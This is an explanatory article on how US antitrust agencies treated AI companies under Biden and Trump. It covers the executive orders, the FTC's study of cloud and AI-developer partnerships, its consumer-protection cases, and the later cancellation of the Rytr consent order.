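# US antitrust policy toward AI under Biden and Trump

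## What did Biden's executive orders ask the antitrust agencies to do about AI?

United States antitrust policy toward artificial intelligence (AI) is how the federal government applies competition law to the companies that build AI systems and those that supply the chips, computing power and data for them. That law consists mainly of three statutes that Congress passed in 1890 and 1914. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has five seats, and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce them. President Joe Biden signed two executive orders that bear on how the two agencies treat AI. The first, in July 2021, dealt with competition across the economy, and the second, in October 2023, dealt with AI and had a section on competition. President Donald Trump revoked both in 2025.

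### The statutes and the agencies

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, monopolization, and attempts to monopolize. The FTC's guide to the antitrust laws explains that the Supreme Court long ago limited the first ban to unreasonable restraints, since even a partnership between two people restrains trade in some sense. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing between competitors, are almost always illegal, and no justification counts as a defense. They can also be crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Being large is not in itself illegal, and a company that wins most of a market with a better product has not monopolized it in the legal sense.

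The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The word "may" lets the government act before harm occurs. The Act also bars the same person from making business decisions for competing companies.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, from the same year, contains an antitrust ban on unfair methods of competition and a separate consumer protection ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The antitrust ban covers everything that the Sherman and Clayton Acts forbid and some conduct beyond them. Only the FTC can bring cases under Section 5.

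An antitrust claim concerns competition between sellers, while a deception claim depends on what a buyer was likely to believe. For example, if the two largest sellers of AI chatbots agree on a minimum price, they break antitrust law even if all their advertising is true. If a small company with a hundred competitors falsely advertises that doctors tested its chatbot, it deceives consumers but barely harms competition.

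The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division both enforce the antitrust laws, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. Before opening an investigation, the agencies consult each other on which should take it. If both want to review the same merger, the disagreement can go to the heads of the two agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that such conflicts are infrequent. Each agency has built up expertise in particular industries, and the FTC says its areas include computer technology and internet services.

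Four of their tools recur in the history of AI policy:

- A merger review begins with the companies. The parties to a large enough deal must notify both agencies and wait before closing it. An agency that wants to look further issues a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait.
- A lawsuit is how an agency blocks a merger or stops conduct when the company will not agree. The DOJ sues in federal court. The FTC can do that too, or it can bring the case before its own administrative law judge, with appeals to the commissioners and then to the courts.
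- A 6(b) study takes its name from a section of the FTC Act. The FTC orders companies to answer written questions about their business and may publish part of what it learns. The FTC (2025) notes in a memo on its powers that these studies need no specific law enforcement purpose, so an order to take part carries no accusation.
- A consent order is a settlement with the FTC. The company admits nothing, but it agrees to stop the disputed conduct or to change its merger, and it faces civil penalties if it later breaks the terms.

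### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, chiefly to the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), an order has legal force only if it rests on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has given the president. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills because it rested on neither. A president therefore cannot use an order to rewrite the Sherman Act or to outlaw a merger that the Clayton Act allows. A later president can generally revoke an executive order.

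Presidents gave orders to the departments but generally made requests of the FTC. Congress allowed them to remove an FTC commissioner only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. Trump's first administration drafted its orders in the same way. American Action Forum's *The Administration’s View of Its Ability to Direct Independent Agencies* found that Trump's order on social media required the FTC to write a report but told it only to consider enforcement action. Lawyers at the Department of Justice argued that the president had wider power because the Constitution lets the president supervise every agency that executes federal law.

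The Supreme Court has since taken that side. On June 29, 2026, it held 6–3 that a president may remove FTC commissioners at will (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Biden issued his two orders before the ruling, and their wording closely follows the customs of that earlier period.

### The 2021 order on competition

Executive Order 14036, *Promoting Competition in the American Economy* (White House, 2021), covers hearing aids, beer, railroads and meatpacking as well as technology. Its opening section says that a few dominant internet platforms use their power to shut out new companies, extract monopoly profits and gather intimate personal information. It also says that small businesses depend on these platforms to survive, and that the platforms' hold on advertising has helped to close local newspapers. The accompanying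 *Fact Sheet* (White House, 2021) adds that the largest platforms had bought hundreds of companies in ten years, some of them allegedly to shut down a future competitor, and that federal agencies had too often let the deals through without meaningful examination.

Based on this diagnosis, the administration said it would enforce the antitrust laws with particular attention to serial mergers, purchases of "nascent competitors" (young companies that might grow into rivals), the accumulation of data and the surveillance of users. It would also consider network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it and so protect companies that are already large. The White House noted that the government may challenge a merger years after the companies have completed it. It also wrote that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".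 The opposite argument later became common in debates about AI and China.

The requests that followed differed in force according to whom they addressed.

| Addressee | Wording | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General and FTC chair | "encouraged" | Enforce the antitrust laws vigorously; review the merger guidelines and consider revising them |
| FTC chair | "encouraged", at the chair's discretion | Consider rules on unfair data collection and surveillance, and on unfair competition in major internet marketplaces |
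| Secretary of Commerce | "shall" | Study competition in mobile apps and report within a year |
| Secretary of the Treasury | "shall" | Report within 270 days on how the entry of large technology companies into consumer finance affects competition |

The order's binding provisions on technology called for reports. Although a president can instruct the Attorney General, the order only encouraged enforcement, probably because presidents are wary of seeming to steer prosecutions. A general clause near the end is similarly cautious. It encourages independent agencies to comply wherever the order does not otherwise specify what they should do.

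The order also created the White House Competition Council, led by the director of the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff. Its members included the Attorney General and seven cabinet secretaries, and its chair was to invite the heads of the FTC and four other regulators. The Council was to coordinate the order's 72 initiatives and look for further ones, including changes in legislation. It could not discuss current or anticipated enforcement actions, so it had no formal role in deciding whom the agencies would sue.

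Biden's July 2021 executive order on competition, signed sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not mention AI. It became relevant to AI later because Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which own large platforms, also became major suppliers of computing power to AI developers and invested in them. The order's policy of suspicion toward large platforms that buy young rivals and accumulate data therefore applied to these companies' AI business too.

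### Section 5.3 of the 2023 order on AI

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. Most of it concerns safety, civil rights, workers and the government's own use of AI. Competition appears among its eight guiding principles, and the working provisions are in the four paragraphs of section 5.3, "Promoting Competition".

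Under Section 5.3(a), the head of each agency that develops policies or regulations on AI "shall" use their authority to promote competition in AI and related technologies, as appropriate and consistent with the law. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, so this duty applied to the DOJ and other departments but not to the FTC. Section 5.3 doesn't mention the Antitrust Division by name.

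The first item in the paragraph's list of ways to promote competition is addressing "concentrated control of key inputs". The guiding principles list these inputs as semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data. The worry is that a company that both rents out computing power and builds its own AI could withhold computing power from a rival that depends on it. But holding a scarce input is lawful in itself. To win a case, an agency would have to prove that the company used its position to exclude rivals and so gain or keep a monopoly, or that it bought the input in a merger likely to lessen competition.

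The order next calls for stopping unlawful collusion, which the Sherman Act already required. It also calls for preventing dominant firms from "disadvantaging competitors", which is looser language than the law's, since a firm that competes fairly by offering a cheaper or better model also disadvantages its competitors. An executive order cannot alter a statute, so the phrase could guide an agency's choice of cases but could not help it win one. Finally, the order calls for new opportunities for small businesses and entrepreneurs.

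In the one sentence addressed to the FTC, the White House encouraged the agency "to consider, as it deems appropriate, whether to exercise" its existing powers, including the power to make rules. This was a very mild request. It also combined two aims that the law treats separately: fair competition in the AI marketplace, and the protection of consumers and workers from harms that AI may enable. The FTC could pursue the second aim by suing a company for false claims about its AI, which would not be an antitrust case.

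Paragraph (b) is firmer and more detailed because the Secretary of Commerce answers to the president. It concerns the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor research and manufacturing in the United States. It directed the Secretary to open membership of the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body under that Act, to startups and small firms, and to set up mentorship programs. It also directed the Secretary to give small companies more access to specialty equipment, datasets from the CHIPS research programs, and design and process technology. It asked the Secretary only to consider attaching conditions to funding for commercial research facilities, such as giving startups that design AI chips some of the capacity.

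In paragraphs (c) and (d), the White House told the Small Business Administration, which backs loans and runs support programs for small companies, to favor regional clusters that were planning AI institutes for small businesses. The agency was also told to review whether its loan programs cover the cost of adopting AI, to publicize those programs, and to set aside up to $2 million in prize money for startup accelerators that teach AI. That is the only sum of money in section 5.3, and it would not have paid for training one leading model. These measures are industrial policy intended to bring new companies into the market, and they did not require anyone to investigate the companies already there.

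### What the agencies did

Results came mainly from the 2021 order. The FTC and the DOJ issued new merger guidelines in December 2023. Under the guidelines, the agencies may examine a series of small acquisitions as a whole, and they treat mergers involving platforms separately. Both kinds of deal were concerns in Biden's order. The guidelines explain how the agencies will judge a merger, but they do not bind courts. In August 2022 the FTC used its consumer protection powers to take the first step toward a rule on commercial surveillance, including questions about automated decision-making, but Biden's term ended without a final rule. The Treasury and Commerce reports arrived months late, in November 2022 and February 2023.

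After the 2023 order, the FTC under Chair Lina Khan opened a 6(b) study of AI partnerships, in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that also buys its computing services. The FTC had been able to conduct 6(b) studies since 1914 without a president's encouragement, so it is hard to say how much the order contributed.

### The objection to rules from above

Critics of the 2021 order objected more to its method than to its targets. In the Department of Justice's *Statement on Revocation of Biden-Harris Executive Order on Competition*, Abigail Slater, who headed the Antitrust Division when Trump revoked the order, contrasted free markets with "enabling regulators and bureaucrats to prescribe outcomes". Foley & Lardner's *Takeaways From President Trump’s Revocation of Biden-Era Executive Order on Competition* similarly contrasts a "top-down competition policy" with traditional case-by-case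 enforcement. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, makes a legal objection in *Pushing the Limits?*. It accepts that the FTC has broad powers to investigate and judge cases but denies that it can act as a legislature and change the laws it enforces.

Biden defended the order at the signing by saying that "capitalism without competition isn't capitalism; it's exploitation," as reported in Constantine Cannon's *President Biden Signs Sweeping Executive Order to Promote Competition*. The order's legal justification was that Congress had already charged more than a dozen agencies with protecting competition, through statutes on meatpacking, shipping, banking, telecommunications and other industries. The White House presented its requests as a call to use those mandates.

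Foley & Lardner described Biden's order as having "directed" more than 70 agency actions, but the order did not direct the FTC to do anything about mergers or platforms, and every enforcement case still had to satisfy a court under the existing statutes. Still, a president's request has some influence on a chair the president chose. The American Action Forum had made that point about Trump's order, whose soft wording it read as a way to influence the FTC without appearing to compel it.

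The critics have the stronger argument on rulemaking. The 2021 order encouraged the FTC to curb non-compete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival employer, and in April 2024 the FTC banned most of them by rule. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, holding that Congress had never given the FTC the power to make substantive rules on unfair methods of competition. The 2023 order invited the FTC to consider a competition rule for AI, which would have faced the same obstacle, but the FTC never proposed one.

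## What did the FTC say and do about AI under Lina Khan?

Lina Khan, a legal scholar known for writing about Amazon's market power, chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025. Under her, the agency warned that a few large companies could take control of AI, studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and sued several small companies over AI products. It filed no antitrust complaint against an AI developer, or against a cloud company over its AI business.

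### Khan's argument

Khan made the case for regulating AI most fully in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* (Khan 2023), a New York Times essay published in May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She compared AI's emergence with the start of Web 2.0 in the mid-2000s, when Facebook and Google built up popular free services. The companies funded those services by tracking their users, and some of them bought or locked out firms that threatened their position. Khan blamed policy choices for this outcome and wanted officials to choose differently with AI.

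To build an AI model, a startup needs chips, cloud computing and vast amounts of data, and a handful of companies control most of the supply. FTC staff added skilled engineers to the list in a June 2023 post. Several of the companies that control these inputs also sell AI products. The economic concern, as in Biden's 2023 order, was that a cloud company could withhold computing power from a competing startup or overcharge it, which economists call foreclosure. Foreclosure works only if the startup has few other suppliers, and it is profitable only if the cloud company gains more from weakening a rival than it loses in rental income.

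In Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024), Khan described a search for such chokepoints in every layer of the "AI stack", from chips and computing power up to models and applications. The chip layer looked the most concentrated. At an FTC summit in January 2024, Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt University pointed out that Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the factories need.

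Khan also opposed "national champions", large firms that a government shields from regulation because their industry is strategic. In a March 2024 speech, she argued that such protection slows innovation, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2024). In *Lina Khan on AI and More*, an interview with Krugman (2026), she used Boeing as a cautionary example. The government let Boeing buy its last American rival in the 1990s, and Khan thinks the lack of competition probably contributed to Boeing's later safety failures.

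In the same interview, Khan said that companies selling computing power have a conflict of interest. They earn more when AI models use more of it, so they may have little reason to make models efficient. Her example was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that rivaled American models in early 2025 with far fewer resources. But DeepSeek is also evidence against part of the 2023 essay, because if an outsider can catch up with less computing power, control of computing power is a weaker barrier than Khan suggested.

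The essay cited older technology companies as evidence that intervention can help. IBM began selling software separately from its computers in the late 1960s while under antitrust scrutiny, and an American software industry grew. The government also made AT&T open its patents to other firms. In both cases the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit, which Khan's FTC never did over AI.

### "No AI exemption"

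Khan's best-known line on AI, "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books", comes from an April 2023 press release announcing a joint statement by four agencies (FTC, 2023). *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* (Chopra, Clarke et al.) dealt mostly with discrimination in lending, housing and hiring, and created no new duties. The head of the Civil Rights Division signed for the Justice Department, and the Antitrust Division did not take part. Khan also applied the no-exemption principle to competition, and the press release mentions unfair methods of competition alongside deceptive practices.

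### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A startup can then adapt the model and run it on any computers it chooses, and the developer cannot cut off access to that copy. The startup thus avoids one of the chokepoints, though it still needs chips to run the model.

FTC staff wrote in July 2024 that open-weight models could lower costs and widen choice, and Khan praised them to startup founders the same month. Staff also warned that a company might attract users with an open model and then close later versions. They treated openness as a matter of degree, since a developer may release the weights but keep the training data secret or restrict commercial use. The FTC endorsed open models but issued no rule, so companies could still keep their models closed. In 2026 Khan still told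 Krugman that open models could be a source of competition.

### The study of AI partnerships

The FTC's main work on competition in AI was a 6(b) study. On January 25, 2024, the agency sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to Akin's *FTC Launches Inquiry into Generative AI Investments and Partnerships* (2024). The FTC demanded the contracts, the reasons for each deal, internal analyses of its effect on competition, and records of how far each partner could influence the other. The companies supplied information until September.

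FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) on January 17, three days before Trump took office. They suggested that the partnerships might be a new strategy for large technology firms, which had previously relied more on acquisitions. An earlier FTC study had counted 616 deals that five such firms made over about a decade without having to report them to the agencies in advance. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon also hired the leaders of Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, respectively, and licensed the startups' technology without buying the companies.

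The sums below come from company statements and press reports that staff compiled.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

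FTC staff could examine the terms more closely in the confidential documents. They could publish these details only in anonymous form, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding concerns.

- **Equity and revenue.** The cloud companies received large stakes or rights to profits, and in some cases a share of the developer's revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. OpenAI's profit payments to Microsoft reportedly had a cap of $92 billion.
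- **Control and consultation.** At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.
- **Exclusivity and parity.** Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one developer could not release a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.
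- **Shared resources.** Developers received discounted computing power. In return, cloud companies gained access to technology, financial data and sometimes engineers. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's.

### How the money circulates

Amazon's deal with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how an investor's money can return to it as revenue. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend $4 billion over five years on Amazon's cloud, for the computing power it needs to train Claude and answer users' questions. Amazon also sells access to Claude to its cloud customers through a service called Bedrock.

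If Anthropic meets the commitment, Amazon receives $4 billion in cloud revenue and still owns its stake, but it must pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. If supplying the computing costs $2.5 billion, for example, Amazon would have spent a net $2.5 billion on a stake priced at $4 billion. Staff called this "circular spending" and noted that it may reduce the investor's potential loss. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

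Staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. At least one of the cloud companies had said publicly that it made the two deals separately.

Circular spending does not in itself break antitrust law. Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, and Anthropic got money and computing power that it might otherwise have struggled to find. The arrangement could harm competition if it makes it hard for Anthropic to leave Amazon or for other developers to get chips. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to train its future models on Amazon's own chips. Those chips are available only through Amazon's cloud, so moving to another cloud later would require rewriting software. But Anthropic also had an investment and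 a cloud contract from Google, which gave it more bargaining power than a developer with one supplier.

### The risks and the limits of the study

FTC staff named three areas to watch, starting with access to computing power and talent. A cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit what it supplies to others. Staff had some evidence of scarcity, though not of deliberate exclusion. One cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips. In 2023 a cloud company reported that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. A general shortage could explain both reports.

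The second was the difficulty of switching suppliers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. Contracts can also make switching harder, because a developer that has promised to spend billions with one supplier has less to spend elsewhere.

The third was sensitive information. All three cloud companies develop AI models that may compete with their partners'. At least one received weekly figures on its partner's revenue, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure that AI would need. The FTC technologists' summary of the study left open how far the companies shared such information between their cloud, investment and AI teams. This matters because a cloud company needs some of the information to plan its data centers but could also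 use it to copy a partner's product.

Staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law. They did not define an antitrust market or collect evidence from competitors outside the three partnerships, though they wrote that a proper analysis would need such evidence. They also wrote that a partnership can sometimes be preferable to a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which can block mergers, had opened inquiries into both of Anthropic's partnerships and closed them without action.

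### Ferguson's partial dissent

The commissioners voted 5–0 to let staff publish the report. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner whom Trump made chair three days later, supported publication because he thought the public deserved to understand the deals. But in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected to the chapter on areas to watch. He argued that a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, and advised readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

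Ferguson shared much of Khan's suspicion of the large technology companies. He thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to their dominance, and he wanted the FTC to stop them from blunting that challenge by controlling AI developers. He also feared that hasty regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined the dissent. She wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) that the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant role in shaping AI. She suggested that future work might examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

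Ferguson was right about the evidence, as staff acknowledged. His objection to the chapter is weaker, because staff mostly listed possibilities and said what more they would need to know. His own concern about large companies controlling AI developers was a prediction of the same kind.

### The joint statement and the Nvidia inquiry

In July 2024 Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Antitrust Division, issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* with the competition authorities of the European Union and the United Kingdom (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the main risks it identified as concentrated control of key inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and deals that large companies could use to neutralize competitors. The four agencies responded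 to these risks with the principles of fair dealing, interoperability (products that work with those of other companies) and choice, according to Akin's *US, EU and UK Competition Authorities Publish Joint Statement on AI Competition* (2024). The statement did not change any country's law or commit the agencies to bringing a case.

The New York Times reported that the agencies had agreed the month before that the Justice Department would investigate Nvidia and the FTC would investigate Microsoft and OpenAI. The concern about Nvidia was that it might punish customers who also bought other companies' chips. Switching to those chips is also hard because Nvidia's CUDA software, which millions of developers use to program its chips, works only with Nvidia hardware.

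Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena, but Nvidia denied receiving one. The department had filed no complaint against the company by the end of Biden's term. Agencies often close investigations without an announcement, so the lack of a case does not show that investigators cleared Nvidia. Khan told Krugman in 2026 that the FTC had heard concerns about Nvidia as a gatekeeper, but she did not describe any findings.

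### Operation AI Comply

The FTC brought cases over AI under its consumer protection powers. In September 2024 it announced five of them as Operation AI Comply. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Three cases concerned businesses that promised customers easy income from online stores, often with the help of AI. The FTC alleged that one of them, Ascend, had defrauded customers of at least $25 million. The fifth case was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from it.

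None of these cases was about market power. The defendants were small, and banning their false claims did not change who controlled chips or cloud computing. The FTC's best-known inquiry into a leading developer was also mainly about consumer protection. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information on whether ChatGPT had harmed people through false statements about them or poor data security. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC’s Hands off Artificial Intelligence* criticized the demand as part of an attempt to extend the agency's reach.

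### Statements, studies and complaints

From March 2023 to January 2025, the FTC asked for public comments on cloud computing, held a panel and a summit, published staff posts on AI competition, signed the joint statement with Europe and completed the partnership study. It filed no antitrust complaints about generative AI in that time, but late in 2024 it opened an antitrust investigation of Microsoft that was still going on when Khan left.

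Two actions were almost exceptions. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. The complaint, filed almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, covered chips for data centers and driver-assistance systems. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a legal statement about the ban on shared directors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but did not join the suit.

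*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2025), which reviews her term, lists AI partnerships among the FTC's market studies, along with infant formula shortages and the companies that manage drug benefits. The major monopolization suits she cited were against Facebook and Amazon, and neither was about AI.

### Was the concern speculative?

Critics said from the start that Khan had not identified a problem to solve. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* complained that her 2023 essay lacked both the regulatory issue and the "how" that its title promised. Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* called the partnership study a "nothing-burger" with no disturbing findings.

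Later events partly supported the critics. Four days after the FTC published the study, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI could get new computing capacity from other suppliers if Microsoft first declined to provide it. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of cloud services from Amazon. The strictest exclusivity arrangement in the study had therefore loosened without a lawsuit, although the FTC's scrutiny may have encouraged the change.

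Khan replied that an agency that waits for proof of a monopoly acts too late. She told Axios that the aim was to tackle monopoly "before it becomes fully fledged". In July 2024 the four agencies wrote of acting before harms became "entrenched or irreversible", as quoted in Law360's *US, UK, EU Antitrust Enforcers Outline AI Principles*. Small deals can turn out to matter. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 for a reported $370 million, and Annapurna now designs the chips on which Anthropic trains its models. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and did not sue over the purchase until 2020.

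The Clayton Act allowed Khan to challenge deals before they harmed competition, including purchases of only part of a company's stock. But a court would still have expected the FTC to define a market and show likely harm in it. The agency needed evidence from rival developers and cloud companies to do that, and it had sent orders for its study only to the partners themselves.

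## What did Trump revoke, and what has the AI Action Plan's review of FTC cases changed?

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, and Biden's order on competition that August. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, told the FTC to look for investigations and orders that hold back AI. The FTC has since canceled a consent order against one small company, Rytr, and continued its broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft.

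### The two revocations

Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the government's policy. Agencies had to review what they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The FTC had issued no competition rule for AI, so there was little to undo on competition.

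Trump revoked Biden's 2021 competition order on August 13, 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14337* (2025) does so in a single sentence without giving reasons, but the antitrust agencies offered some. In an FTC statement, Ferguson objected that Biden's order had encouraged "top-down competition regulations" and had laid the basis for "undue hostility toward mergers and acquisitions". The Department of Justice called the order overly prescriptive and described changes the Antitrust Division had already made to its handling of mergers, none of which had required a revocation. The division was again letting uncontroversial deals close before the waiting period ended and was again willing to settle merger cases.

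Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, disputed Ferguson's account. In a post that Common Dreams (2025) reproduced, he wrote that the agencies had revived dormant powers granted by Congress, and that the numbers on mergers and enforcement showed no undue hostility. His first point doesn't hold for the ban on non-compete clauses, which a federal court had set aside after finding that Congress had not granted the power to issue it.

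The revocation ended Biden's requests and the legal basis of the White House Competition Council. It did not change the antitrust statutes or anything the agencies had issued under their own authority. Foley & Lardner noted that the 2023 merger guidelines and a new merger notification form were still in use in August 2025. The FTC separately gave up the non-compete ban, pausing its appeals in March 2025 and dropping them that September.

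### Regulation as a barrier to competition

In his 2021 order, Biden mostly blamed dominant companies and lax enforcement for weak competition. In *Executive Order 14267*, signed in April 2025, Trump instead blamed federal regulations that keep new companies out of markets. Agency heads had 70 days to list their regulations that create monopolies, unnecessary barriers to entry or other limits on competition, and to recommend which to rescind or modify. The FTC chair had to ask the public for examples and then combine the agencies' lists into one for the White House budget office.

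The order does not mention AI, but its reasoning can apply to AI rules. For example, a safety rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would hardly affect a company with $50 billion in revenue, but a startup with $3 million could not afford it. Repealing the rule would help the startup, but would not help it get chips or computing power, the barriers that worried Khan. There were also few AI-specific federal regulations to repeal.

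The way presidents address the FTC has changed. Biden "encouraged" its chair to act, while Trump wrote that the chair "shall" issue a request for information within ten days.

### The Action Plan's two instructions

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 proposed actions. One passage concerns the FTC and contains two instructions:

- Make sure that no investigation opened under Biden relies on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation".
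- Go through the FTC's existing orders, including settlements and court injunctions, and try to change or cancel those that place an undue burden on AI innovation, "where appropriate".

The first instruction covers only investigations begun under Biden, so it excludes the FTC's 2026 investigation of AI labs. The second has no time limit and is not confined to AI companies. *A View from DC*, a column published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, pointed out that every big technology company operates under an FTC consent order and might now argue that the order hampers its innovation.

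The plan does not specify who should carry out the review. According to the IAPP column, the FTC itself is the most likely reviewer, and the plan lacks the force of an executive order. The commissioners make the final decision on changing orders that the FTC issued itself. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets them change an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when the public interest requires it. The company may object, but it has little reason to oppose lighter terms. Federal courts issue injunctions, so the FTC must persuade a judge to change those.

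The plan also does not define an undue burden. Nearly every order burdens a company in some way, so the test depends on how much burden is too much. John Lopatka, an antitrust professor at Penn State, told Bloomberg that the effect would depend on how the FTC defined "unduly", in a story republished by Insurance Journal (2025). Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Biden, expected "any company with a lawyer" to argue that an investigation impedes AI innovation, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025).

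Lawyers also disagreed about whether the plan concerned antitrust. Reed Smith's *America's AI Action Plan* discussed the instructions as a possible change to the FTC's consumer protection work on deceptive AI marketing. Mintz's *Does Trump's AI Action Plan Handcuff the FTC and Antitrust Enforcement?* (2025) warned that the review could also weaken scrutiny of technology mergers and of investments in AI developers.

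The wording is broad enough to cover both antitrust and consumer protection, since the FTC investigates and issues orders in both fields. In practice, the second instruction, on orders, mainly affected consumer protection, because the FTC had no antitrust orders against AI developers. The first, on investigations, could affect antitrust through the Microsoft investigation. Neither instruction clearly covers lawsuits already in court, such as the FTC's antitrust cases against Meta and Amazon, and neither applies to the Justice Department, which was investigating Nvidia.

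### The Rytr case

Rytr sells a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, for purposes ranging from essays to song lyrics. One of them wrote customer reviews. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, a user could enter a few words and receive a detailed review containing claims the user had never supplied. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

The commissioners voted 3–2 in September 2024 to bring the case, using two theories of liability under the consumer protection part of Section 5. The first, "means and instrumentalities", holds a company responsible for giving others the means to deceive the public. The second was that offering the tool was an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use.

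Rytr settled under a consent order, which became final that December. The order barred it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose, but the company could keep selling its other tools.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do. He wrote that the same theory would let the FTC condemn anyone who makes pencils, paper or word processors. He thought the approach risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

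On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only two commissioners, set the order aside. Their reasoning in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* followed the dissents closely. They listed three situations in which courts or the FTC have accepted the "means and instrumentalities" theory, and found that Rytr fit none of them:

- The company itself supplied deceptive marketing material. The complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might have produced some.
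- The product is inherently deceptive. The complaint acknowledged that Rytr's tool could write an editable first draft of a review, which an honest customer might want.
- The company knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any such use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

In their view, the unfairness claim failed because the complaint did not show that the tool was likely to injure consumers or that any injury outweighed the benefits. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and gave up its right to a 30-day response period, so nobody argued against it.

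The commissioners identified a real gap in the complaint, since the FTC had not pointed to any fake review that reached a consumer. Ferguson's comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil does not supply false details about a product, and thousands of reviews from one account are at least a reason to suspect fraud.

The decision is also the clearest evidence of what the FTC means by an undue burden. The commissioners reasoned that because Rytr had broken no law, the order protected nobody, so any burden it imposed was undue. They did not estimate how much the order had reduced business or innovation. This reasoning would not justify canceling an order that is expensive to obey but rests on a valid legal claim.

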